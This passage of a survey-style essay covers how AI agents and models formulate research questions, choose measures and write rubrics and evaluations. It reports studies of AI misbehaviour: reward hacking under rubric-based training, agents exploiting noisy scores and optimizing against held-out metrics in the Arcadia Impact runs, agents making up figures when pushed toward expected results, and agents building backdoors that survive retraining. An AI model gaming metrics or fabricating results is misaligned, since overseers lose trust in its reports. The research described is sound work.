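The scoring favoured SGHA because its template supplies ambiguities, assumptions and a formal statement, all of which earn credit under the rubric. The judges saw "not provided" wherever another system had no such field. Claude Opus did better on clarity, technical detail and scope, which depend less on the template. With 15 outputs each, the overall difference of 0.15 between SGHA and Claude Opus is too small to mean much. On the rubric's scale, a 6 is a plausible formulation that still needs substantial refinement.

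The results of this comparison suggest that a good procedure can help a small model write a more complete problem statement, but they don't show that anyone would want the problem solved. Human researchers did not grade the outputs, and the judges did not assess whether the questions were new or their claims correct.

### One dataset, many measures

Even a clear question leaves the choice of measure open. Researchers have studied this by giving many teams the same data and hypothesis. In a 2018 study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

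BLADE, a benchmark that Ken Gu and colleagues published in 2024, applied a similar idea to language models by comparing agents' analytical choices with those of human experts. Later studies have run large numbers of agents on the same problem and measured how much their conclusions varied.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents each test six loose hypotheses about the market, using ten years of trades and quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. One hypothesis was about whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%.

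Both results can be true if the price rose by roughly 11% a year (1.061 / 0.954 ≈ 1.11), because dollar volume is the number of shares traded times their price. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates lay within a quarter of a percentage point of each other. As with the two measures of flattery, more runs would not have shown which answer the requester wanted.

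Smaller choices could matter as much. Some agents measured market efficiency by how strongly one price movement predicts the next. Those that ignored the direction of this relationship found a typical change of +1.6% a year, while those that kept the direction found −0.6%.

The choice of model strongly influenced the choice of measure. On market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the measure just described, and every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used a different one. On volume, 34 of 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who ran Codex several times would see almost perfect agreement and might take that as evidence that the measure was right.

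Gao and Xiao also tested whether the agents could settle on a best measure. Written reviews by other agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed it within some groups of measures, but apparently because the agents imitated the reports. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

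The agents considered a narrower range of methods than people had. All 150 fitted a straight trend line. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58% of the human teams had calculated relative changes, which no agent did. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have steered the agents towards trend lines.

On another problem, the agents were about as varied as people. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a hypothesis that 73 human teams had already tested. Over 20 runs each, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 per team in a sample of the human teams. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes.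 Claude Code used each method in 70% of its runs. No agent's model exactly matched any human team's, but most estimates in all three groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### When the measure is fixed but the conclusion is not

Agreeing on a measure in advance removes only some of the disagreement. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told agents exactly which quantity to estimate in each of three datasets, one of them the red-card data. The agents still had to decide which other variables to adjust for, how to handle missing data and which statistical model to use. Of 4,946 runs, 67% passed an audit by another model. Estimates from the runs that passed ranged from negative to positive on a question about television news and political opinions.

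The prompt also affected the verdicts. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. But agents openly encouraged to hunt for supporting results supported the hypothesis far more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a clearer effect of belief alone. They gave agents opposite views on four disputed questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposite views got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they chose what to try next. The gap widened further when they picked a result to report. On immigration and welfare, it reached 72% of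 the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

A reader would have had trouble spotting the problem. Of 160 reports, 86% passed a review by another model, and in 31 of 40 sampled reports, a majority of human reviewers found no major error. The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, as readers of a published paper would, not the 99 analyses the agent had set aside.

Alizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that an anti-immigration view in the prompt changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. The findings may differ because Miao and colleagues made each agent select a single result, which gives a preference more influence over the outcome, while Alizadeh and colleagues counted every estimate. The two studies also used different models.

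In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, explicitly instructing Claude Code to look for supporting results raised the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, while the estimates themselves hardly changed. Under this instruction, the agent tended to leave out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. This rule is part of operationalization, and setting it before the analysis would make such shifts in verdicts much easier to detect.

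Because agents can run analyses so easily, they can also help expose these choices. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. When they applied it to the human teams' analyses of immigration, 13.5% of them fell in the most extreme 5% of reasonable results.

Gao and Xiao had one agent list alternatives to the research choices made in ten published papers, and another rate each alternative before anyone had seen its results. The second agent accepted 952 of 1,857 options as valid, rejected 281, and marked the other 624 as questionable, a category that includes cases where it was debatable whether a measure fitted the concept. One paper's conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used its published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative.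 The exercise cost $28 to $96 per paper.

A model thus did much of the proposing and screening of measures. Its ratings are not an independent standard of validity, and Gao and Xiao warn against treating them as verdicts on the papers. For the two definitions, someone still has to decide which outcome the paper was meant to be about.

### A correct proof of an easier problem

This problem also arises in mathematics, even though software can check a proof. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a mathematician or a model writes a statement in a formal language and then a proof. Lean checks that each step follows, so if it accepts the proof, the formal statement is true. But it can't check whether that statement matches what the person who posed the problem had in mind.

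In late November 2025, Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's mathematical questions. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion that Nguyễn (2025) started, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy".

The problem starts with several whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The sum of 1/(*d* − 1) over the bases *d* must be at least 1. For example, the bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

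Much depends on whether 1 counts as a power, since *d*⁰ = 1 for every base *d*. If it does, the available powers of 3, 4 and 7 are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The three 1s make every total up to 3. Adding the 3 extends this to 6, the 4 to 10, and the 7 to 17. No gap appears as long as each new number is at most one more than the sum of the numbers before it, a condition known as Brown's criterion.

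A short calculation shows that the condition always holds. Call the next number *M*. For a base *d*, let *dᵉ* be its first power that is not below *M*. The smaller powers of *d* add up to

1 + *d* + … + *dᵉ*⁻¹ = (*dᵉ* − 1)/(*d* − 1) ≥ (*M* − 1)/(*d* − 1)

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least *M* − 1, because the sum of 1/(*d* − 1) is at least 1. So *M* is never more than one above the running total, and every positive whole number can be made.

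If 1 does not count, the list for the same bases begins 3, 4, 7, 9, so 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 cannot be made. The argument then fails at its first step, and proving that the gaps eventually stop is much harder. The bases must also have no common factor, because multiples of 3, for example, can only add up to multiples of 3.

Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, solved the easier of two versions of an Erdős problem. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes two mathematicians who seem to disagree about this. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the conjecture on the website, and even somewhat stronger. Terence Tao explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which left a weaker problem that followed from Brown's criterion. Erdős stated the problem in three papers and left the hypothesis out of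 two.

Alexeev and Tao can both be right, because they compared the Lean statement with different things. The statement matched the words on the website, but those words did not match the problem Erdős presumably intended. Lean could not have detected either kind of mismatch. A person could have become suspicious because the proof was so short for a problem that had been open for decades.

Models also make mistakes when they translate a problem into Lean themselves. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), a post on a code-sharing site, reports a test of Aristotle on 823 problems from an analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő. Aristotle produced complete proofs that Lean accepted for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements had the same meaning as the original problems. Textbook problems are usually worded more carefully than research questions, so translation may be harder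 in research.

A benchmark of Erdős problems from the research group Epoch AI gives the model each conjecture already translated into Lean, and the model must prove either the conjecture or its negation. This should expose some bad translations, because a statement with a missing condition is often false for a trivial reason, and a model would quickly disprove it. But if a mistake makes the statement true but easier, as in problem 124, the model would still earn full credit unless someone compared the statement with the original question.

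## Rubrics and evaluation plans written by models

Once somebody has supplied the right statement, Lean can check a proof of it exactly. An experiment plan has no such checker, so somebody has to write criteria for judging it, which takes people a long time. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 101 research requests with human-written rubrics, took more than 2,800 hours of work, about 28 hours per request. Many developers now have models write the criteria instead, and use these criteria both to grade research and to train other models.

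### Criteria extracted from finished papers

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to write better research plans by grading its attempts against criteria drawn from published papers. Models did nearly all of the data preparation. Llama 4 Maverick picked out up to three new ideas in each paper that had helped its authors solve their problem. For each idea, it wrote a reference solution, 15 criteria for a good plan, and a research goal describing the situation the authors had faced beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose 10 of the 15 criteria for quality and variety, and kept only the best set of goal, criteria and solution from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, and similar collections from medicine and from eight quantitative fields.

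One of the goals is to develop an automated way to improve the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. Five of its ten criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. The other five cover points missing from the goal, such as trying a wide range of uses for each tool and having a rule for when to stop editing.

The model in training, Qwen3-30B, is given only the goal and writes a plan. The grader is a frozen copy of the same model from before training, and it is also given the criteria and the reference solution. Grading is easier than planning because the grader can compare the plan with something close to an answer key. For each criterion, the grader checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which cover faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless expense, and lists any violations. A criterion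 counts as met only if it finds none.

Score = (criteria met without a violation / all criteria) − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the required format, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a plan addresses eight of the ten criteria, but the grader finds its stopping rule vague and its way of exploring tools wasteful. That leaves six criteria met, for a score of 6/10, or 0.6. At 800 words, the same plan would score 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which is lower than the 0 given to a short, correctly formatted plan that meets no criteria.

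Goel and colleagues added the word limit because plans grew much longer during their early experiments. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion, and model judges also tend to favour long answers. The limit applies only to the finished plan, so the model can still reason at any length before writing it.

### What the experts approved

To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts compared the trained model's plans for 100 goals with plans the model wrote before training. Three experts assessed each goal, taking up to 45 minutes each, or up to 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons (±5.3 points) and gave its plans an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the earlier plans. Their answers to more specific questions were less uniform.

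| Which plan is better in this respect? | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Investigates the question soundly | 72.5% |
| Makes clear what to do | 43.7% |
| Avoids unnecessary steps and complexity | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. The frozen grader did not register the added complexity and scored the plans as more economical as training went on, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored them as less economical. The two graders' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 training steps, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

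The experts rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. This is good evidence that most of the criteria belong in the rubrics, but little evidence about whether the rubrics are complete, because the experts rated only the criteria listed and a missing one could not lower that percentage.

Even with good criteria, scores also depend heavily on the grader. The experts were fairly lenient and found that even the untrained model's plans satisfied 73.8% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4, following the stricter procedure, graded the reference solutions as satisfying only 24.1%, although Llama had written them with access to both the paper and the criteria. Goel and colleagues attribute the low score to vague summaries by Llama. The two figures are for different texts, but a gap this large suggests that the graders also had different standards for satisfying a criterion. When three leading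 models graded the plans from the expert study, their majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' (a kappa of 0.297).

The criteria came from papers whose authors had already found a question, chosen a method and seen the results. Llama therefore had to recover a formulation that people had worked out, which is much easier than producing one. Some of the unstated criteria in the documentation example also look like features of the published method, so a plan that solved the problem differently could lose marks. Goel and colleagues leave judgments of novelty and value to the researchers who write the goal.

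The extracted criteria were still useful. In trials with a smaller model, plans satisfied 29.7% of the criteria after training with both the criteria and the general guidelines, but only 20.9% after training with the guidelines alone. But some of what the models learned was not specific to any field. Training on medical papers improved machine-learning plans by 15%, and it worked better for the preprint plans than training on other preprints did.

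### Criteria written from the request alone

For a new question there is no finished paper to consult, so the model has to work out the criteria from the request. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people at this task, using 1,147 pairs of chatbot replies where it was known which reply people preferred. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the replies. Model judges then tried to pick the preferred reply with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human-written rubric.

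| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Across all seven models tested, the human rubric beat the model's own by an average of 26 points, on a test where guessing would give 50%. The models could apply good criteria fairly well but had trouble writing them.

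The gap is probably smaller for ordinary replies. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse reply was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. But a poor research plan can have all these features too, so such pairs are a reasonable test for judging research.

The models' rubrics missed some human criteria and included superfluous ones. The best of five methods for generating rubrics recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, and it was helped by broad headings that people had written. Depending on the method, 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call these hallucinations, which is too harsh. Most human rubrics had four to six items, while the method with the best recall wrote 14.6 on average. Even if it had matched each of five human criteria exactly once, about two thirds of its list would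 have been unmatched. The missing criteria are therefore the more serious problem.

Two of the published examples concern requests that nobody should carry out as written. In one, the user wants Java code that translates every query from one database language to another. The human rubric requires the reply to admit that covering every case is unrealistic and to define a smaller task. The model's rubric checks for specific libraries the user never mentioned, and so favours a reply that falsely claims to cover everything. In the other, the user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the reply to ask for the rate, whereas the model's rubric gives credit for correct arithmetic at an assumed rate of 3%.

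In both cases the model had written criteria for answering the request and none for questioning it. Deep research agents show the same tendency when they carry on even though a detail is missing, and a rubric like this would reward them for it.

Using more compute to generate rubrics did not improve accuracy. When GPT-4o mini generated 32 rubrics per request instead of four, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria per request, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

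### Rubrics for research reports

Research reports are harder to grade than chatbot replies because they are long and can be good in many ways. Sharma and colleagues collected rubrics with 2,593 criteria, none written by a model. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, so a report can lose marks for errors and digressions. One person wrote each request and its rubric, a second reviewed them, and a third made the final changes. These people had technical backgrounds and worked on subjects they knew, but were not necessarily specialists.

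Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve the wording. They had it expand each criterion with qualifications and examples, then measured how closely a model judge agreed with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, whereas adding a few short examples to the original criteria had raised it by 0.01 to 0.03. The model only had to clarify criteria that people had already chosen, but it apparently changed what some of them required.

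More detail can make a rubric worse even when its meaning doesn't change. *DEER* (2025) compared model judges with specialists who had rated 45 research reports. Splitting the rubric into many small items lowered the judges' agreement with the specialists and with one another. Both kinds of agreement were highest when the judges also had expert guidance on each task, which pointed out things a non-specialist might overlook. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics captured the general intent of human ones but missed their finer criteria. Showing the model human rubrics for similar requests made its own rubrics more like the human ones.

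Some developers think careful selection of model-written criteria can replace experts. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial reports, starts with a large pool of these criteria and keeps those that model judges apply consistently and that distinguish between reports. Its developers checked the judges against human experts on a sample before relying on them for the rest. The resulting rubrics clearly separated ten commercial research systems.

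These filters test whether a criterion is reliable and useful for ranking. Construct validity requires both properties, but they do not establish it. A criterion such as "contains at least 20 tables" would be easy to apply consistently and would separate reports very well, even if the number of tables had little to do with their quality. Agreement with experts about whether a report meets a criterion also does not show that they would have chosen that criterion.

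*RubricAtlas* (2026) uses more human knowledge to choose criteria by looking for analyses that recur across many expert reports of the same type. If most analysts who assess a company examine its debts, for example, a new report should probably do so too. Criteria drawn from many reports are less likely to reflect one author's approach than those drawn from a single paper. But they still depend on experts having already written similar reports, and they could penalize a report for omitting a customary analysis that is irrelevant to the case.

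### Training on model-written rubrics

A rubric with gaps may be good enough to compare two existing reports but not to train a model, because training rewards the model for exploiting the gaps. One response is to keep changing the rubric during training, as Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) did for their research agent in *DR Tulu*. Before training, they searched the web for each question and had GPT-4.1 write criteria from the documents they found. During training, the agent answered each question several times. GPT-4.1 compared the answers and added criteria for strengths the rubric had missed and for faults the answers shared. For instance, if the agent began raising its citation score by copying its sources word for word, a new criterion could penalize the copying.

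To keep the list short, the system drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, then keeps those with the most varied scores. This makes sense for training, since a criterion that every answer fails cannot show which answer is better. But if no answer questions a faulty request, the system will also discard any added criterion that checks for this.

Training with these rubrics raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. People had written or checked the rubrics in all four benchmarks, so the improvement extended beyond the standard used in training. The gains did not depend on a stronger model's judgment. After 1,000 training steps, the average was 59.6 when GPT models wrote and applied the criteria and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the small model from which the agent was built, did so. Searching before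 writing the criteria helped a little. In shorter trials that started from 54.7, the average rose to 56.7 with criteria based on a search and to 55.6 with criteria written from the model's memory.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) reported a less favourable result in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with automatically generated rubrics, using either a weak or a strong judge. Three leading models then rechecked the judge's verdicts. The researchers counted how many credits all three rejected, among criteria for which the trained model had just begun to receive credit.

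In medicine, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, though the weak one made them about seven times as often. Using a better judge therefore removed much of the score inflation.

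The strong judge did not remove all of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. A panel of three models compared answers from before and after training in the medical run with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions, but when it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

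Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Only 8.6% went to checking whether statements were true or penalizing unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The trained model's answers became much longer and contained more false claims. The evidence linking these changes to the rubrics' weighting is correlational, and the three judges that worked without a rubric were also models, but all three found the same decline.

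Human-written rubrics have a milder form of the same imbalance. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, 76.1% of the weight rewards including content, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same conflict between judgments made with the rubric and those made without it. Shao and colleagues used HealthBench as one of their four benchmarks, so part of their agent's improvement may reflect fuller answers rather than better ones.

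The experts in Goel and colleagues' study, however, preferred the trained model's plans overall, which is stronger evidence of real improvement than any model's score. The training used a word limit and guidelines that penalized flaws as well as omissions, and it stopped early once a second grader disagreed with the first. People added each of these precautions after noticing that the score missed something.

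### Telling a sound plan from an unsound one

Grading a plan against ten specific criteria is easier than having to decide what makes a plan sound. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the harder task. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments, but not the results, from papers submitted to the ICLR conference. Twelve models then judged whether the experiments could properly test the hypothesis. In TASTE, the question was which of two proposals researchers preferred.

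The correct answers came from the soundness scores ICLR reviewers gave each paper. Ho and colleagues used only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed and left out those with middling scores, which gave them 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, approval fell to 19.9% for unsound proposals and 36.2% for sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had been the best at rejecting unsound proposals, rejected every proposal under this instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, approving 28% of the unsound proposals and 66% of the sound ones.

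ICLR's reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, and may have marked down a plan because the experiment had failed. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers, one per proposal, judged 327 of the proposals from the same extracts the models had seen. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound, so the reviewers' knowledge of the results does not explain the models' leniency.

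The table compares how the experts and the models did on these 327 proposals, with the ICLR reviewers' scores as the standard. The experts' row is calculated from the counts implied by the other published percentages.

| | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average model, ordinary instructions | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| Average model, strict instructions | 15.8% | 26.7% |
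| GPT-5.4, ordinary instructions | 27.4% | 56.3% |
| Experts | 8.2% | 58.0% |

The experts approved about as many of the sound proposals as GPT-5.4 did, but far fewer of the unsound ones. They still rejected 42% of the proposals that reviewers had found sound, perhaps because an extract leaves out details or because good results had made the reviewers more generous. The experts could infer only part of the reviewers' judgment from a plan, but they inferred more of it than these models did. Newer models have since replaced all 12 and may compare differently with the experts.

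The models did react to obvious faults. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It caught subtler flaws less reliably. Access to the literature did not solve the problem. ScholarEval, an agent that looks up related work before judging an idea, still approved 65.7% of the unsound proposals at the strictest setting reported.

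These results help explain why Goel and colleagues made their grader list a plan's weaknesses before going through the criteria. They had found that small models graded too leniently, and listing weaknesses first brought the grader's verdicts closer to those of stronger models.

### Whole evaluations from a short description

Some tools write the test cases as well as the criteria. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool of the same name that builds an evaluation of a model's behaviour from a short description, with or without example conversations. One agent expands the description into an account of what to measure and why. Another invents situations that might bring out the behaviour. A third plays the user in each situation and simulates any tools, and a judge scores the resulting conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations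 that score at least 7. The researchers used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including one kind of sycophancy. Planning, refining and generating the evaluations took a few days.

In the chatbot example, the researcher could type a definition of flattery and receive 100 scored conversations. Bloom would take over much of the operationalization, including choosing the situations, wording each message and deciding what counts as a high score for each transcript. The researcher would still have to define the behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues also recommend generating a small sample first and checking that it captures what the researcher intended, which they call the most hands-on phase.

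The researchers tested Bloom on models they had instructed to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as flattering users or becoming steadily more cheerful. Nine of the ten scored clearly higher for their odd behavior than the same models without the instruction. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, Bloom's scores on 40 conversations correlated strongly with the researchers' own (0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation), though the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes.

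In the test with odd behaviours, the researchers used the same description to instruct the odd model and to generate the evaluation. A high score therefore shows that Bloom can detect the described behaviour, but not that the description captures the construct. Someone who defined flattery as excessive praise would get a reliable test of excessive praise, but the test would not show that the chatbot also abandons correct answers.

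The choice of model also affects what Bloom measures. When the researchers asked for questions to test political bias, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did, while GPT-5's were mostly neutral. The increasingly cheerful model scored about six points above the ordinary one when some of the other models played the user, but only about one point above it when GPT-5 did.

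Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues tested whether four Claude models favour themselves when judging. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable when the team changed the number of examples or the length of the conversation. It changed much more when they varied how long the evaluating model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every version, but the order of the other three depended on this reasoning length, which has nothing to do with bias.

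In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues at Meta (November 2026) describe a system that also repairs its own tests. An agent turns a company's past code changes into tasks for coding agents, then runs models of known relative strength on each candidate benchmark. If the results look wrong, for example because a weaker model beats a stronger one, the agent looks for the cause and edits its queries, prompts or settings. Engineers rated a 5% sample of the tasks at 2.3 for quality and 2.6 for grading accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 3.

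Checking whether a benchmark correctly ranks models of known strength requires no human labels. But a stronger model is usually better at most things, so a benchmark could pass this check while measuring something other than what the company cares about. Shahidi and colleagues describe their checks as necessary but not sufficient, and keep people in the process to look for problems the agent cannot repair.

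Models also leave gaps when the task description is complete. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests for 165 software applications. The specifications described every behaviour that the original tests covered, and the researchers had removed ambiguities and contradictions. They then planted faults in the programs to see whether the tests would catch them. The best agent's tests caught 55% of the faults, and four of the six agents stayed below 40%. As with rubrics, the main weakness was omission. Many of the test suites were too small and missed input combinations that would have exposed a fault.

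Evaluations written by people contain mistakes too, and models can help find them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit that checks whether the parts of a benchmark, such as the instructions and the scoring code, are consistent with each other. In two prominent benchmarks for agents, the audit found weaknesses in evaluations that people had already reviewed.

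## Noticing that an objective is wrong and changing it

An audit can find some faults in a benchmark before anyone uses it, but others show up only in the results. For example, a score may reach its maximum within an hour, or keep rising while the work gets no better. To take over revision, an agent would have to notice such problems and then improve the objective, and it may do only the first.

### How people revise their criteria

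People often find out what they want by looking at results. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professionals design an evaluation for a model that picked out the names of things such as companies from 100 tweets. A tool suggested criteria, which the participants could edit, and they graded sample outputs as good or bad. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also learned what their criteria were as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift.

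Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns.

That could be a sensible correction or a lower standard. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt. Its participants were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs, and models also adapted their criteria to the outputs they were given. Some of the new criteria may have suited only those examples. People normally revise criteria as they work, but a revised criterion still needs to be checked separately.

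### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In August 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three automated research runs. In the team's standard setup, four to six Claude agents receive a task and a description of the scoring metric. They work for about 16 hours and make a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. Each submission is scored on a held-out test and ranked on a leaderboard, and the agents can read one another's work.

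To find out what an agent was trying to do, the team copied its conversation partway through a run and interviewed the copy. They asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without rivals, a leaderboard or a single winner. A model judge then compared the agent's stated goal and actual behaviour with the researcher's intent, and scored the agent from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended result).

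In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts, such as the colour red, a dog and a triangle, so that it could supply the missing members of a bundle. They were scored on the model's accuracy on held-out data, and the model also had to meet a minimum standard of general coherence. Scores rose steadily, but the interviews showed that some agents had lost focus without the researcher noticing. One had abandoned its own work to copy a rival, and another had dismissed the public metric and begun optimizing directly for the held-out one. A third had concluded that differences in the held-out score were mostly noise, and spent more than ten submissions exploiting that noise. It said it would have stopped much sooner without the competition.

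The second run was about backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. The agents had to install one that would survive further training without making the model less capable. The official test applied one fixed round of further training, which the agents' backdoors survived so easily that they saturated the metric at once. The agents then independently built harder tests and used them to improve their methods, eventually finding a way to make the backdoors survive. The team considers this result correct and useful, and calls the run by far its most successful. When it repeated the run with one fewer agent, the new agents also noticed the saturation, built stronger tests and tried equivalent strategies.

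The third task was to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety are spreading to the researchers who use it. Model judges scored the post, and the agents soon worked out that the scores were unreliable because the same text had received both 3.0 and 5.75. They then exploited the noise instead of improving the post, which had barely changed after about 150 submissions.

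The team asked the agents to try something new, which led to a slightly larger edit, and then changed how the judges' scores were weighted. It also gave the agents a draft that the human researcher was writing, which they dropped when it didn't score well. After each intervention, the agents went back to exploiting the noise. A rerun with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions had much the same result.

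The rerun contained some real research, although the researcher had dismissed it entirely. One agent restarted with an empty memory and began collecting data from a forum for alignment researchers. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

### Why the backdoor run went better

The team's explanation is that the agents in the backdoor run could no longer do what the task literally asked by raising the score, so they were free to pursue its intended purpose. This is plausible, but the three runs also differed in other ways.

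A score stuck at its maximum is one of the easiest faults to notice, and the obvious remedy is a harder test. The agents kept the researchers' goal and the same kind of test, and changed only the difficulty. It is less obvious how to build a harder test of whether a blog post is good.

The unreliability of the scores may also matter more than the presence of a score. In both other runs, a lucky result could move an agent up the leaderboard, so agents had an incentive to keep trying without improving anything. Averaging several scores for each submission would have weakened that incentive. The restarted agent's behaviour suggests that competition may have contributed too. A saturated metric removes both incentives because no agent can get ahead by luck or effort.

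The original instructions for the third task told the agents to maximize the score, which conflicted with the later requests to do better research. The instructions also fixed the conclusion in advance, and the team suspects that this led the agents to infer that misrepresenting results was acceptable. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) provides some independent support for this. In that study, agents had correctly judged that some analyses could not be completed, but they abandoned that judgment and made up plausible figures when the prompt asked them to favour results close to the original paper's.

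The three cases show that agents can build a harder metric without being asked, but not how often this happens or what causes it, because the team chose them as illustrations and changed the task, the metric and the noise level all at once. The reruns show that the behaviour is repeatable, but they kept the features whose effects are in dispute. A better experiment would give agents the backdoor task with an easy, a hard or a noisy test, each with and without a leaderboard.

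The interviews are also weak evidence on their own. The team acknowledges that an agent can lie, and asking an agent what it would do without a leaderboard hints at the answer. The team did not report an independent test of the agents' new metrics, so the main evidence that they were better than the old metric is the team's own judgment that the run succeeded.

### Comparing one measure with another

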